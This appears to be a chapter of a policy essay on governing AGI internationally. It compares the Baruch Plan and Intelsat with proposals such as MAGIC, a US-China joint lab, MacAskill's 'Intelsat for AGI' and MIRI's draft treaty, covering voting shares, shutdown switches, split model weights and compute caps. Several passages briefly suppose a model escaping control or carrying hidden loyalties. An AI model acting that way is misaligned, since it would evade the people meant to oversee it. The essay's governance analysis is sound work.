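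Mistrust was growing too. The two governments disagreed about Poland, Germany and Iran, and in February 1946 the public learned that Soviet spies had stolen atomic secrets. But mistrust alone can't explain the failure, because states that trust each other have little need for an international authority. Mistrust hurt the plan by making inspections a problem that no wording could solve. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to attack, and Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in the country at all. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* makes the related point that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity.

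Some people blame the Baruch Plan's failure on its timing, but there is little reason to think an earlier offer would have succeeded, because it would still have required Stalin to accept inspectors. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. An offer then might have earned some goodwill, and it would have given away few secrets, because Soviet spies were already inside the Manhattan Project.

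The remaining explanation for the plan's failure is its design. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites a RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues add that rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Baruch was not solely to blame for this flaw, since the Acheson-Lilienthal report also left dealing with the bombs until last and set no date for the United States to stop making them.

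Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several of these causes would each have been enough on their own. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan without something as drastic as Stalin's death or equal military power on both sides. It follows that a fairer order of steps is necessary for an agreement between rivals but far from sufficient. Of these causes, the order of steps still deserves the most attention from anyone designing an AGI treaty, because designers can change it, unlike who governs the other country.

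American leaders also misjudged how long they would stay ahead. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. He controlled the secret information, so few people could contradict him, and Truman believed him. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the senior science officials, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and they favoured sharing scientific information. A government that expects to keep its monopoly for 20 years sees little to lose if talks about giving it up fail.

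The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and governments later settled for the much weaker IAEA, founded in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted measures may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich likewise observes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that nuclear governance grew out of what states would accept rather than the most foolproof instruments.

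### How the United States came to share its satellites

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but the United States launched the first communications satellite a year later and stayed ahead in that field, so it could have built a global system alone. In May 1961, six weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy promised Congress a global satellite system along with a Moon landing. Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, describes what happened next in its study *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

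Kennedy's government wanted a quick propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, above all in developing countries. A system that Washington imposed on everyone would have undermined that goal. The United States also needed other countries to agree to set aside radio frequencies for satellites, and to build or allow the ground stations that would receive the signals.

The other motive was concern about AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, which planned its own satellites. These would mainly have served the profitable routes between rich countries. In 1962 Congress instead created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company under government influence, and told it to work with other nations. Telephone and other communications carriers received half of COMSAT's shares, and the public bought the rest. This is a useful precedent for an AGI project because the government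 overrode a leading company's plans and compensated its industry with a stake. But the government controlled every American rocket, so AT&T could not have launched anything without its help, whereas AI companies own most of their own chips.

The United States kept the first negotiations small and avoided the UN, where it feared that the Soviet Union would cause delay and that developing countries would demand one vote per country. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. In August 1964 the United States, the European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. Its first satellite launched eight months later, and by 1969 its network covered the world in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

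### A majority, but not over everything

Members of Intelsat contributed capital and paid for what they used. In return, they received satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and their companies could compete for contracts. COMSAT managed the system day to day.

Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system, which favoured the United States because it made the most international telephone calls. Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1 percent and says that it could never fall below 50.5 percent, because new members together could take no more than 17 percent of the votes and every founder would give up the same proportion of its share. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since a 17 percent cut would reduce 60.1 percent to 49.9 percent. A starting share of 61 percent would fit, since it would fall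 to about 50.6 percent.

So the United States could block any decision, but to pass 14 kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5 percent of the votes on top of its own. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, the extra share required for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, fell to 8.5 percent. The Europeans could therefore delay the United States on those matters, but could not stop it if Canada, Japan and Australia all agreed. Most votes were unanimous.

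### Interim agreements and the decline of the American share

The Europeans accepted American control partly because the agreements were temporary. The 1964 text required the United States to call a conference on definitive arrangements, in which every member would have a say over policy. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink by then, which would put the Europeans in a stronger bargaining position. The Americans accepted this because they cared most about the early decisions, especially which kind of satellite to build. They wanted, and got, a system of satellites in high orbits that stay above one spot on the Earth, which needed fewer satellites and cheaper ground stations and could serve poor countries.

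The new negotiations began in February 1969 and took more than two years. The definitive agreements came into force in February 1973. They capped the American share of the vote at 40 percent regardless of use, and gave every country one vote in a new assembly. They also created a procedure for approving separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had forbidden. COMSAT had to hand over management by 1979. The United States kept its promise, though it had tried to prolong the interim period for as long as it could.

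The Soviet Union didn't join Intelsat, because most of its long-distance calls were domestic and an international network offered it little. In 1968 it proposed its own organisation, Intersputnik, which began work in the early 1970s and remained tiny in comparison. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, then lost business to domestic and regional satellites and to undersea fibre-optic cables. Competition on the busy routes forced it to cut prices everywhere, because its rules required it to charge all customers the same prices. With the Cold War over, the United States no longer needed Intelsat to win friends abroad, and it became a private company in 2001.

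### Sharing control while still ahead

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Satellites, 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agreement did the United States need? | Its main rival's | Its allies' |
| What did it concede at the start? | Almost nothing | Sole control over 14 kinds of decision |
| What did it keep? | Its bombs, until the last stage | A veto and day-to-day management |
| How long did it expect to stay ahead? | Many years | A limited time |
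| What did others give up early? | Secrecy about their resources | Money and the right to run separate systems |

Intelsat worked because the United States gave up some control immediately and promised to give up more by a definite process. The Baruch Plan offered to surrender the American nuclear monopoly completely, but only after every other country had done its part. That promise was harder to believe than a modest concession made at the start. The United States also gained something from sharing satellites that it could not get alone, whereas many of its leaders in 1946 thought that sharing the bomb would only deprive them of their best weapon.

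Another answer to the problem is to wait until the leader's advantage has gone. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries out. For AGI this could mean waiting too long. But the gap between the United States and China in AI is much smaller than the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, and near-equality makes a balanced exchange easier to design. It also makes a race more dangerous if the talks fail, as the Armstrong model showed.

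However, equality is harder to recognise in AI. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, since even an old and crude bomb changes a country's position, while that of AI is continuous. Two nuclear powers can feel safe with arsenals of different sizes, but a country six months behind in AI may not feel safe and may refuse to freeze the gap.

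### Whether Intelsat's success carries over

Intelsat ran a service and restricted separate networks, but it did not try to stop countries from learning how to build satellites, and European governments kept learning. Its near-monopoly came partly from American coercion. From 1965 a presidential directive barred American rockets from launching other organisations' communications satellites, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. Advanced chips might give the members of an AGI project similar leverage. However, the launch restrictions could protect Intelsat's market without being perfect, since a few competing satellites would have done little harm, while one competing AGI project could defeat the purpose of the closed phase.

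Intelsat's members could also ignore Intersputnik because it didn't threaten them. An alliance of friendly countries modelled on Intelsat would do nothing by itself to stop a Chinese AGI project. To end the race, the country leading an AGI project would have to share control with its allies, as the United States did through Intelsat, and with its rivals, as it tried to do with the Soviet Union through the Baruch Plan.

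Military value is another difference, and the bomb's history suggests how much it matters even among allies. Britain had moved its atomic scientists into the Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in wartime to go on cooperating. Truman learned of the agreement later and ignored it. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. In 1964 the United States readily shared satellites with Britain, but its armed forces kept separate classified systems, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. An AGI project could not easily exclude military uses, because the same model might design drugs, plan cyberattacks and analyse intelligence.

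Forethought acknowledges most of these differences and still considers a project with limited membership feasible. Its best argument is that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, which gives Taiwan and the Netherlands bargaining power. This could well persuade Washington to share control with a few allies, although stronger partners may also hold out longer.

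The interim agreement is the part of Intelsat most worth copying and the part most likely to go wrong. It depended on the leader's advantage shrinking, so that the junior members would be stronger when they negotiated the definitive arrangements. If AGI set off an intelligence explosion, whoever controlled the project could be far stronger by then and would have less reason to keep the promise to renegotiate. Under the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the definitive arrangements would be due within five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Junior members would do better to insist on settling them before the project trains its most powerful systems, while the leader still needs their chips and consent.

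## Who belongs to the project and who decides

Junior members can hold a leading country to its promises only if the project's rules give them some power over it. The rules have to cover who may join, who does the research, how members vote and who controls the machines. Published designs range from one laboratory for the whole world to one that only the United States and China would share. The most detailed design falls between these two and is for an organisation of American allies that other countries could join later.

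### MAGIC: a wide ban and a small laboratory

MAGIC, the monopoly that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023, would put all advanced AI research in one secure facility. Any country could sign its treaty but would then have to ban such research at home. Powerful states such as the United States and China might launch the treaty with a few supporters, but they would need to promise early that all other countries could join, because the ban would work better with more signatories.

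Hausenloy and colleagues want few people to take part in the most advanced research, since every additional person could leak it. Signing would therefore not give a country's scientists a place in the laboratory. MAGIC would choose staff for their expertise, check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and try to have many countries represented. Scientists who left could not work on similar projects elsewhere. MAGIC would also vet its findings before sharing them with outside researchers, including those from member countries.

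Members would get a share of the benefits. MAGIC would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, try to prove them safe, and stop building if it couldn't. Its first products would probably be scientific results, such as new medicines, from AI systems that do only one kind of task. Sharing such a result with one more country costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems, and the much larger profits expected from them, would come later.

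Separating the ban from the laboratory makes sense because the ban needs every capable country to take part, while the laboratory becomes harder to protect with each government that sends staff. But most members would then have no way to see what the laboratory was doing. They would have given up their own research and would depend on scientists they had not chosen to tell them whether the work was safe.

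A say in the laboratory's decisions could make up for this. Hausenloy and colleagues expect membership to give influence to countries that a race would leave on the sidelines, but they propose no voting rule, which leaves open who would appoint the director, judge whether a system is safe, and divide the profits. If each country had one vote, as at CERN, governments with no AI industry could outvote the United States and China, and neither would be likely to accept that. Votes in proportion to funding would probably give those two control. If each of them had a veto, they could block each other's proposals, as the great powers do in the UN Security Council.

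As a fallback, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would preserve more independent lines of research and let more countries host a site, but there would be more sites to guard.

### A laboratory shared by the United States and China

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two leading countries in AI own one laboratory together. It rejects disarmament because AI differs from missiles. A treaty that limits missiles benefits both sides, since each can spend the money it saves on schools and hospitals. But an AI model with military uses may also speed up science, cure diseases and create wealth, and a country that gave up the strongest models would lose those benefits too. This is a good argument against giving up advanced AI altogether, but a weaker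 one against a limit near today's frontier, since countries could keep using the models they already have.

Their alternative relies on the fact that a country can give its rival a copy of an AI model and keep the original, which it cannot do with a missile. If the leader always shared its best model, being ahead would bring no decisive military advantage. But either government could share an inferior model and secretly develop a better one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the shared laboratory to be the best in the world, so that each government knows its rival has nothing better.

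The rest of the design follows from this requirement:

- The laboratory would merge a leading American company with a leading Chinese one. Their example is OpenAI and DeepSeek, which would become "OpenSeek".
- It would offer the highest pay, and both governments would direct their AI investments to it, so that it soon had the most compute.
- It would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, each suited to one country's politics and values.
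- The two countries would split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally.

Equal inference compute matters because a model's usefulness to a country depends on how many copies the country can run. Goldstein and Salib point out that a country with one ten-thousandth of its rival's inference compute could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies. But an equal split would take a lot of compute from the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2025, counting only the clusters tracked by the research group Epoch AI, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while China had 231,000. If all of it ran finished models, an equal split would give each country the equivalent of 655,000 H100s, and the United States would have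 to hand over 39 percent of its total. The two countries could also approach equality by giving China most of the new chips, but the US government has spent years trying to keep advanced chips out of China.

Goldstein and Salib do not propose to ban other developers. They rely on the laboratory staying ahead, which conflicts with their hope that it would manage the risks of AI more responsibly. Suppose the laboratory is five months ahead of its best competitor. If it pauses for six months to check a worrying result, the competitor overtakes it, and the two governments can no longer be sure of having the best model. The laboratory could take as long as it needed only if the two governments also limited other developers.

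Secret development would also remain a problem. If each country ran its version on its own machines, it would have the weights and could train them further in private. A secret programme could then try to overtake the joint laboratory by building on its latest model rather than starting from scratch. The governments would still need to inspect each other's data centres, as they would under a ban.

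The proposal's great merit is that it includes both countries that would have to stop racing. But it gives no one else a seat, and Goldstein and Salib do not explain how the two owners would settle a disagreement. With equal votes, either could block the other. That would be useful if a larger training run needed both governments' consent, because a dispute would prevent the run, but dangerous if stopping a run needed both, because a dispute would let it continue.

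### Nine founders and an American majority

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes an alliance with more members, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI" after the satellite organisation. His definition of AGI is much stricter than some people's, requiring a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He thinks most of the benefit of an international project would come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from limits that stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

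The project would have nine founding countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of chips. MacAskill admits that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but he thinks it may be the only feasible way to have any international control over AGI.

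China would not be a founder, because he presumes that the United States would refuse to accept it as one, but it could join later. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. The drawback is that the founding group goes without Taiwan's chip industry, which would have given Taiwan more bargaining power than any other junior founder. Taiwan could still buy shares under the name Chinese Taipei.

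Members would pay for the project in return for equity and would ban frontier training above a compute threshold outside it. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks a decisive lead and the ability to stop and start would be worth it.

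By hiring existing companies, the project avoids starting far behind with a new laboratory, but it also gives the United States influence beyond its share of the votes. All three companies are American or have an American parent, so most of the people who know how to train the model would work for firms subject to American law. The project would own the models and other intellectual property, but it could not own its contractors' experience.

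### When two-thirds is only one country

MacAskill allots 52 percent of the equity to the United States, 15 percent to the eight other founders together, and 10 percent to all countries in good standing, meaning those that keep to the limits on training and do not attack members. The remaining 23 percent is for sale in stages to other countries and to companies. Votes are proportional to equity, but only countries may vote.

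Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States always has. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to deploy a model, need two-thirds. If countries own all the equity, the United States has 52 of 100 votes and needs another 14.7 to reach two-thirds. The other eight founders have 15 in total, so all nine together can just pass a major decision. This resembles Intelsat's original rule for important decisions.

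The protection depends on who buys the shares that are for sale. Companies' shares carry no votes. If the project counts only the shares that do, each share a company buys reduces the total and increases the American proportion. With *n* percent of the equity in hands that cannot vote, the American share of the vote is

52 / (100 − *n*),

which reaches two-thirds when *n* is 22. Companies could buy up to 23.

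| Who owns the 23 percent | Votes in total | US share of votes | Can the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 100 | 52% | No |
| Half countries, half companies | 88.5 | 58.8% | No |
| Companies | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Nobody yet | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |

The last row may matter most. The project sells these shares in stages, so it could start before any have been sold. The United States could then control every decision from the start, and keep that control if American companies bought nearly all the shares. The draft treaty invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to join, and most companies of that size are American. They could increase their own government's voting power by buying these shares, even though the shares themselves carry no votes.

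It is also unclear whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes. In the draft treaty, members get influence over decisions, while non-members in good standing get part of the profits. If none of the 10 percent could vote and companies owned the 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, or about 78 percent.

A second rule in MacAskill's main text would prevent all this. A major decision also needs two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree. The United States would have to persuade five others, however many votes it had. Only four of those could come from the other Five Eyes countries, so at least one of the four chip countries would have to agree, and the chip countries could block a decision if they all opposed it.

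The draft treaty in the appendix omits this rule. Under the treaty's wording, even a favourable sale of shares would give the other eight founders little protection. If a single country bought 15 percent, it and the United States would have enough votes to overrule all eight. When all 100 votes count, opponents would need more than 33.3 votes to block the United States. The eight founders and every country in good standing together have only 25 of the 48 votes the United States does not hold.

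Amending the treaty is a major decision, so if the United States had two-thirds of the votes, it could lawfully rewrite the rules that limit it. The plan therefore meaningfully constrains American power in MacAskill's main text but not in his treaty. He calls the work a draft and expects many of its details to be wrong, so the omission of the founders' rule may be an oversight. He could easily correct it by restoring the rule, applying it to amendments, and counting two-thirds of all equity rather than of voting shares.

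Neither the main text nor the treaty lists starting a larger training run among the major decisions. Holders of two-thirds of the votes would have to approve the project's policy on scaling up its models, but within that policy the United States could decide alone when to train the next system. Junior members would therefore have more say over deploying a model than over creating it. This gap affects safety because a model that escaped control could do harm before anyone deployed it.

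### Shutdown switches and divided weights

MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards in case a founder, above all the United States, ignores the votes and seizes the project once AGI exists. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require at least six founders to agree.

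He suggests Shamir's secret sharing for the last of these. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two members should be able to recover it together. The organisers draw a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and give each member a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two members can use their points to draw the line and read off the 7, but a single point reveals nothing because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height. To require six members, the organisers use a curve with a term in *x*<sup>5</sup>, which takes six points to determine. Real systems do the same with a special arithmetic on whole numbers. For the project, the secret would be the key that decrypts the weights.

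Encryption protects stored weights well, but chips normally need decrypted weights to train or run a model, so the founders would have to unlock them whenever the project was working. A government whose soldiers took over a data centre while the weights were unlocked might get them without anyone's key. The switches are meant to cover this case, but a hostile host would control the building and could try to disconnect them first.

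Switches also create risks. If each of nine governments could shut the project down alone, and each had a 2 percent chance a year of doing so by mistake or because of hackers, the chance of at least one unjustified shutdown would be 1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup>, or about 17 percent a year. That might be acceptable during training, when an unjustified shutdown would mostly cause delays. It would be much worse once hospitals or power grids depended on the system.

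The United States might object even more to the division of the weights. Six of the other eight founders could unlock them without American consent and run the model on the half of the compute outside American territory. This safeguard restrains the United States more than the voting rules do, so it is valuable to the junior members but would be hard to persuade the United States to accept. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches either. As a milder alternative, he suggests that each founder own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. A country could then withdraw its part of the project's computing power but not stop the others.

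The draft treaty keeps only one of these physical measures, the even split of compute between American and foreign soil. It omits the switches and the division of the weights.

### Two projects that would add a competitor

Some plans for international laboratories resemble this project in having several governments, public money and a commitment to safety, but they would not require anyone else to stop. This makes them a useful test of the four-part definition.

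Abecassis and colleagues published their blueprint in November 2025 through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They address "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and resources that cannot keep up with the frontier alone. If these countries adopt American or Chinese models, the supplier can cut them off or exploit their data, but they may become poorer and weaker without those models. Abecassis and colleagues propose that these countries pool compute, researchers and data to build their own frontier models.

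Members would contribute money or resources and could receive licences in proportion to their contributions. Governments would supervise the project, while appointed managers would run it from a few main sites without waiting for consensus. The partnership could have meaningful influence without building the most advanced models, because even a good second-rank model would make members less dependent on foreign suppliers and strengthen their position in negotiations.

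The partnership would find it hard to catch up. In the same October 2025 figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 H100 chips, about 7 percent of the American total. Abecassis and colleagues expect new European data centres to add several hundred thousand chips by 2027. They also say that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that total would include a French researcher who has spent her whole career in California, so it measures how many people the partnership might try to attract rather than how many it has.

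CFG's proposed European CERN for AI has a more developed system of governance. Each member country would have one representative on the board. Votes would be partly weighted by investment, and major decisions would need a large majority. The European Commission might cast a tie-breaking vote. Companies could advise but not govern. Two boards of independent experts would report to the governments instead of the laboratory's director, and one of them would audit the laboratory's safety rules. Members could suspend or expel a country that leaked technology or deliberately obstructed the work.

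These are good rules for a public laboratory, and an AGI project could use several of them. But CFG argues that the world needs "multiple centers of innovation", which is the opposite of exclusivity.

| | Several governments in charge? | Others must stop? | Safety rules on development | How a closed phase would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Yes | Yes | Stop unless the system is proven safe | No date or voting rule |
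| US-China laboratory | Two | No | An intention | No closed phase |
| Intelsat for AGI | Yes, with an American majority | Yes | A policy that members would agree later | New arrangements within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if sooner |
| Bridge-power partnership | Yes | No | An intention | No closed phase |
| European CERN for AI | Yes | No | A framework with set thresholds | No closed phase |

By this test, neither the bridge-power partnership nor the European laboratory is a joint first phase, because each would add another frontier developer if it succeeded. The same is true of the US-China laboratory as Goldstein and Salib describe it, although a merger of two leading companies would at least remove one competitor.

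Europe has started to build something of this kind. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The initiative combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. The laboratory will be non-profit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). It is meant to work on frontier models and reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the start in the second quarter of 2027.

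This is about a thirtieth of what CFG thought a European laboratory would need in its first three years. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading computing cluster of 2027 alone would cost about $10.8 billion. Public compute will let the laboratory do more with its money, but it will probably still start well behind. In the Armstrong model with known capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its closest rival, so a team that far behind does not affect it. The new laboratory is therefore unlikely to make the race much worse soon, but it won't slow the race either.

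### Whether a coalition checks its members

A monopoly on AGI could give whoever controls it enormous power. MacAskill thinks a group of democracies is less likely to abuse that power than a single democracy, for two reasons. Each member fears that another will dominate it, so the members insist on checks. And few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want to be one than a single leader picked at random.

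An example illustrates how strong the second reason could be. Suppose each leader has a 10 percent chance of wanting to rule as a dictator, independently of the others. A project under one government then has a 10 percent chance of having such a leader. If nine governments have equal votes, a majority of at least five leaders would have to want this, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,100.

But this result requires equal votes, which MacAskill's plan does not have. The United States can make every ordinary decision alone, so for those decisions the chance is still 10 percent. The leaders are also not independent. Voters in allied countries often respond to the same economic shocks and political movements, and a crisis over AI could make several governments want emergency powers at once.

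The fear of domination is a better reason, if the members insist on checks before the project begins. They may get less than they want. One of MacAskill's arguments to the United States is that the plan would give it "a monopoly on the development of AGI which it largely controls". The United States will be more willing to join if it keeps more of this control, but the other members will then have less protection.

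A member's own citizens also need protection. The US-China laboratory would give each government a version of the model suited to its politics. The two states might balance each other's power while both used AI against critics at home. MacAskill's treaty partly addresses this by letting members constrain the AI's values, for example by forbidding loyalty to any one country or person. This is one of the most useful rules in the three designs, but inspectors would need a reliable way to detect hidden loyalties. Without the founders' rule to protect it, a United States with two-thirds of the votes could also remove it.

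MacAskill compares his project with private companies under regulation and lists concentration and abuse of power among the project's disadvantages. Several companies now compete, so users and employees can leave one that behaves badly, and no single director controls all the strongest systems. A monopoly would replace that check with oversight by several governments. How good this exchange is depends on the alternative, and private ownership does not keep AI out of one government's reach, as the US government showed when it froze Anthropic's models in June 2026. Giving allied governments a real veto would improve on that, but giving them a seat on a board where the US can always outvote them would add little.

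He also worries that bureaucracy might make an international project slower to decide than a purely American one, and more likely to fall behind its competitors or lose control of AI through incompetence. Involving more governments would also mean more people who could leak its secrets. He supports the plan only tentatively, and has become more hesitant since first writing it, because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. If both are true, a monopoly would bring less benefit but be just as open to abuse.

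More vetoes could help prevent abuse but would add bureaucracy. Setting different rules for stopping and for going ahead would reduce this conflict. For instance, three or four founders could be able to pause a training run for a month, while approving a larger run would require six. CFG suggests a related plan that sets out in advance which new checks apply once the laboratory's systems reach certain capabilities. Members would then not have to invent the checks during a crisis.

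Such vetoes protect members from each other but do little for everyone else. MacAskill's nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests find it harder than a single state does to withhold a technology completely. That would help outsiders get access, but it would also make a closed phase harder to maintain.

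Countries that stayed out of Intelsat for AGI but kept to its limits would share 10 percent of the equity, half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9 percent. Only countries that have contributed more than 1 percent of the investment get board seats, so India would have to invest that much to get one. The project would promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing, but its voters would decide which countries those are.

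## Keeping others from building AGI outside the project

A country outside the project would stay in good standing by not training large models, so somebody has to check that it hasn't. Members need checking too, because each gives up its own frontier research on the understanding that the others have done the same.

### From a number to a working ban

Enforcement starts with a compute threshold because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be before training it. Inspectors can then focus on any group of chips large enough to reach the threshold in a reasonable time. Governments compile a register of where those chips are and who owns them, and inspectors visit data centres to check it against the chips in the racks. Inspectors also have to check what the chips are being used for, because the chips that run a permitted chatbot could also train a banned model. Intelligence agencies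 look for undeclared sites, and governments need penalties they are willing to use if the agencies find one.

Some of these steps are much harder than others. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that most focus on chips already under inspection. They also consider new chips manageable, because so few companies can make them that governments could track every chip from the factory or, at worst, halt production. The weakest step is finding undeclared chips that already exist, and it gets weaker as dangerous systems need less compute.

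### Where the limit would fall

MAGIC, the 2023 plan for a single world laboratory, has two thresholds. National authorities would monitor and audit training runs above the lower "Frontier Threshold" and, by default, prohibit those above the higher "Horizon Threshold". Hausenloy and colleagues give only one figure, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for the size of run that members would order cloud companies to refuse. They argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track the size of training runs for business reasons. But the order would not cover developers that train models in their own data centres.

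MacAskill's draft treaty of January 2026 sets its threshold a thousand times higher, at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and requires permission above that level instead of imposing a ban. According to Forethought, which published the draft, a member could train a larger model if the project approved and could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as methods improve.

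Some older open models already exceed the lower figure. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup>. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train their strongest models, so it is unclear which of today's models have passed 10<sup>27</sup>. The hardware to do so exists. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could reach 10<sup>27</sup> in about four months, and all the American clusters that Epoch AI was tracking in October 2025 could together have reached it in about 11 days.

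A ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would stop outsiders from training almost any new general model of the kind companies now sell. A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> would let them train models with more than 300 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3, and those models would get better each year as training became more efficient. The higher limit is easier to accept but gives a joint project much less room to slow down. Even people who favour strict limits have come to accept higher ones. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote MAGIC, later helped write *A Narrow Path*, which according to Koopmanschap and Barten requires licences from 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and bans training only above 10<sup>27</sup>.

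### The agreement drafted at MIRI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who do not want anyone to build AGI soon, offer a much more detailed plan for enforcement. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, includes a full draft treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing AI. The two countries would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day.

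The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Smaller runs need no permission. Because many existing models exceed the limit and anyone can download some of them, the draft also bans further training of old models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

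Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster that size takes about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP but two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Governments would have 120 days to find and register clusters above this limit, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. They would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

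Inside the facilities, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared computations to see whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs far more bandwidth than running a finished model. The operator would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

Better training methods would gradually undermine a cap on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of ordinary progress. They would therefore restrict research into better general-purpose training, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest, while research on applications such as drug discovery would stay unrestricted.

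To enforce the research limits, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This is the most intrusive part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues say they would rather not need it. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to monitor. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a handful of them working on a different approach with ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

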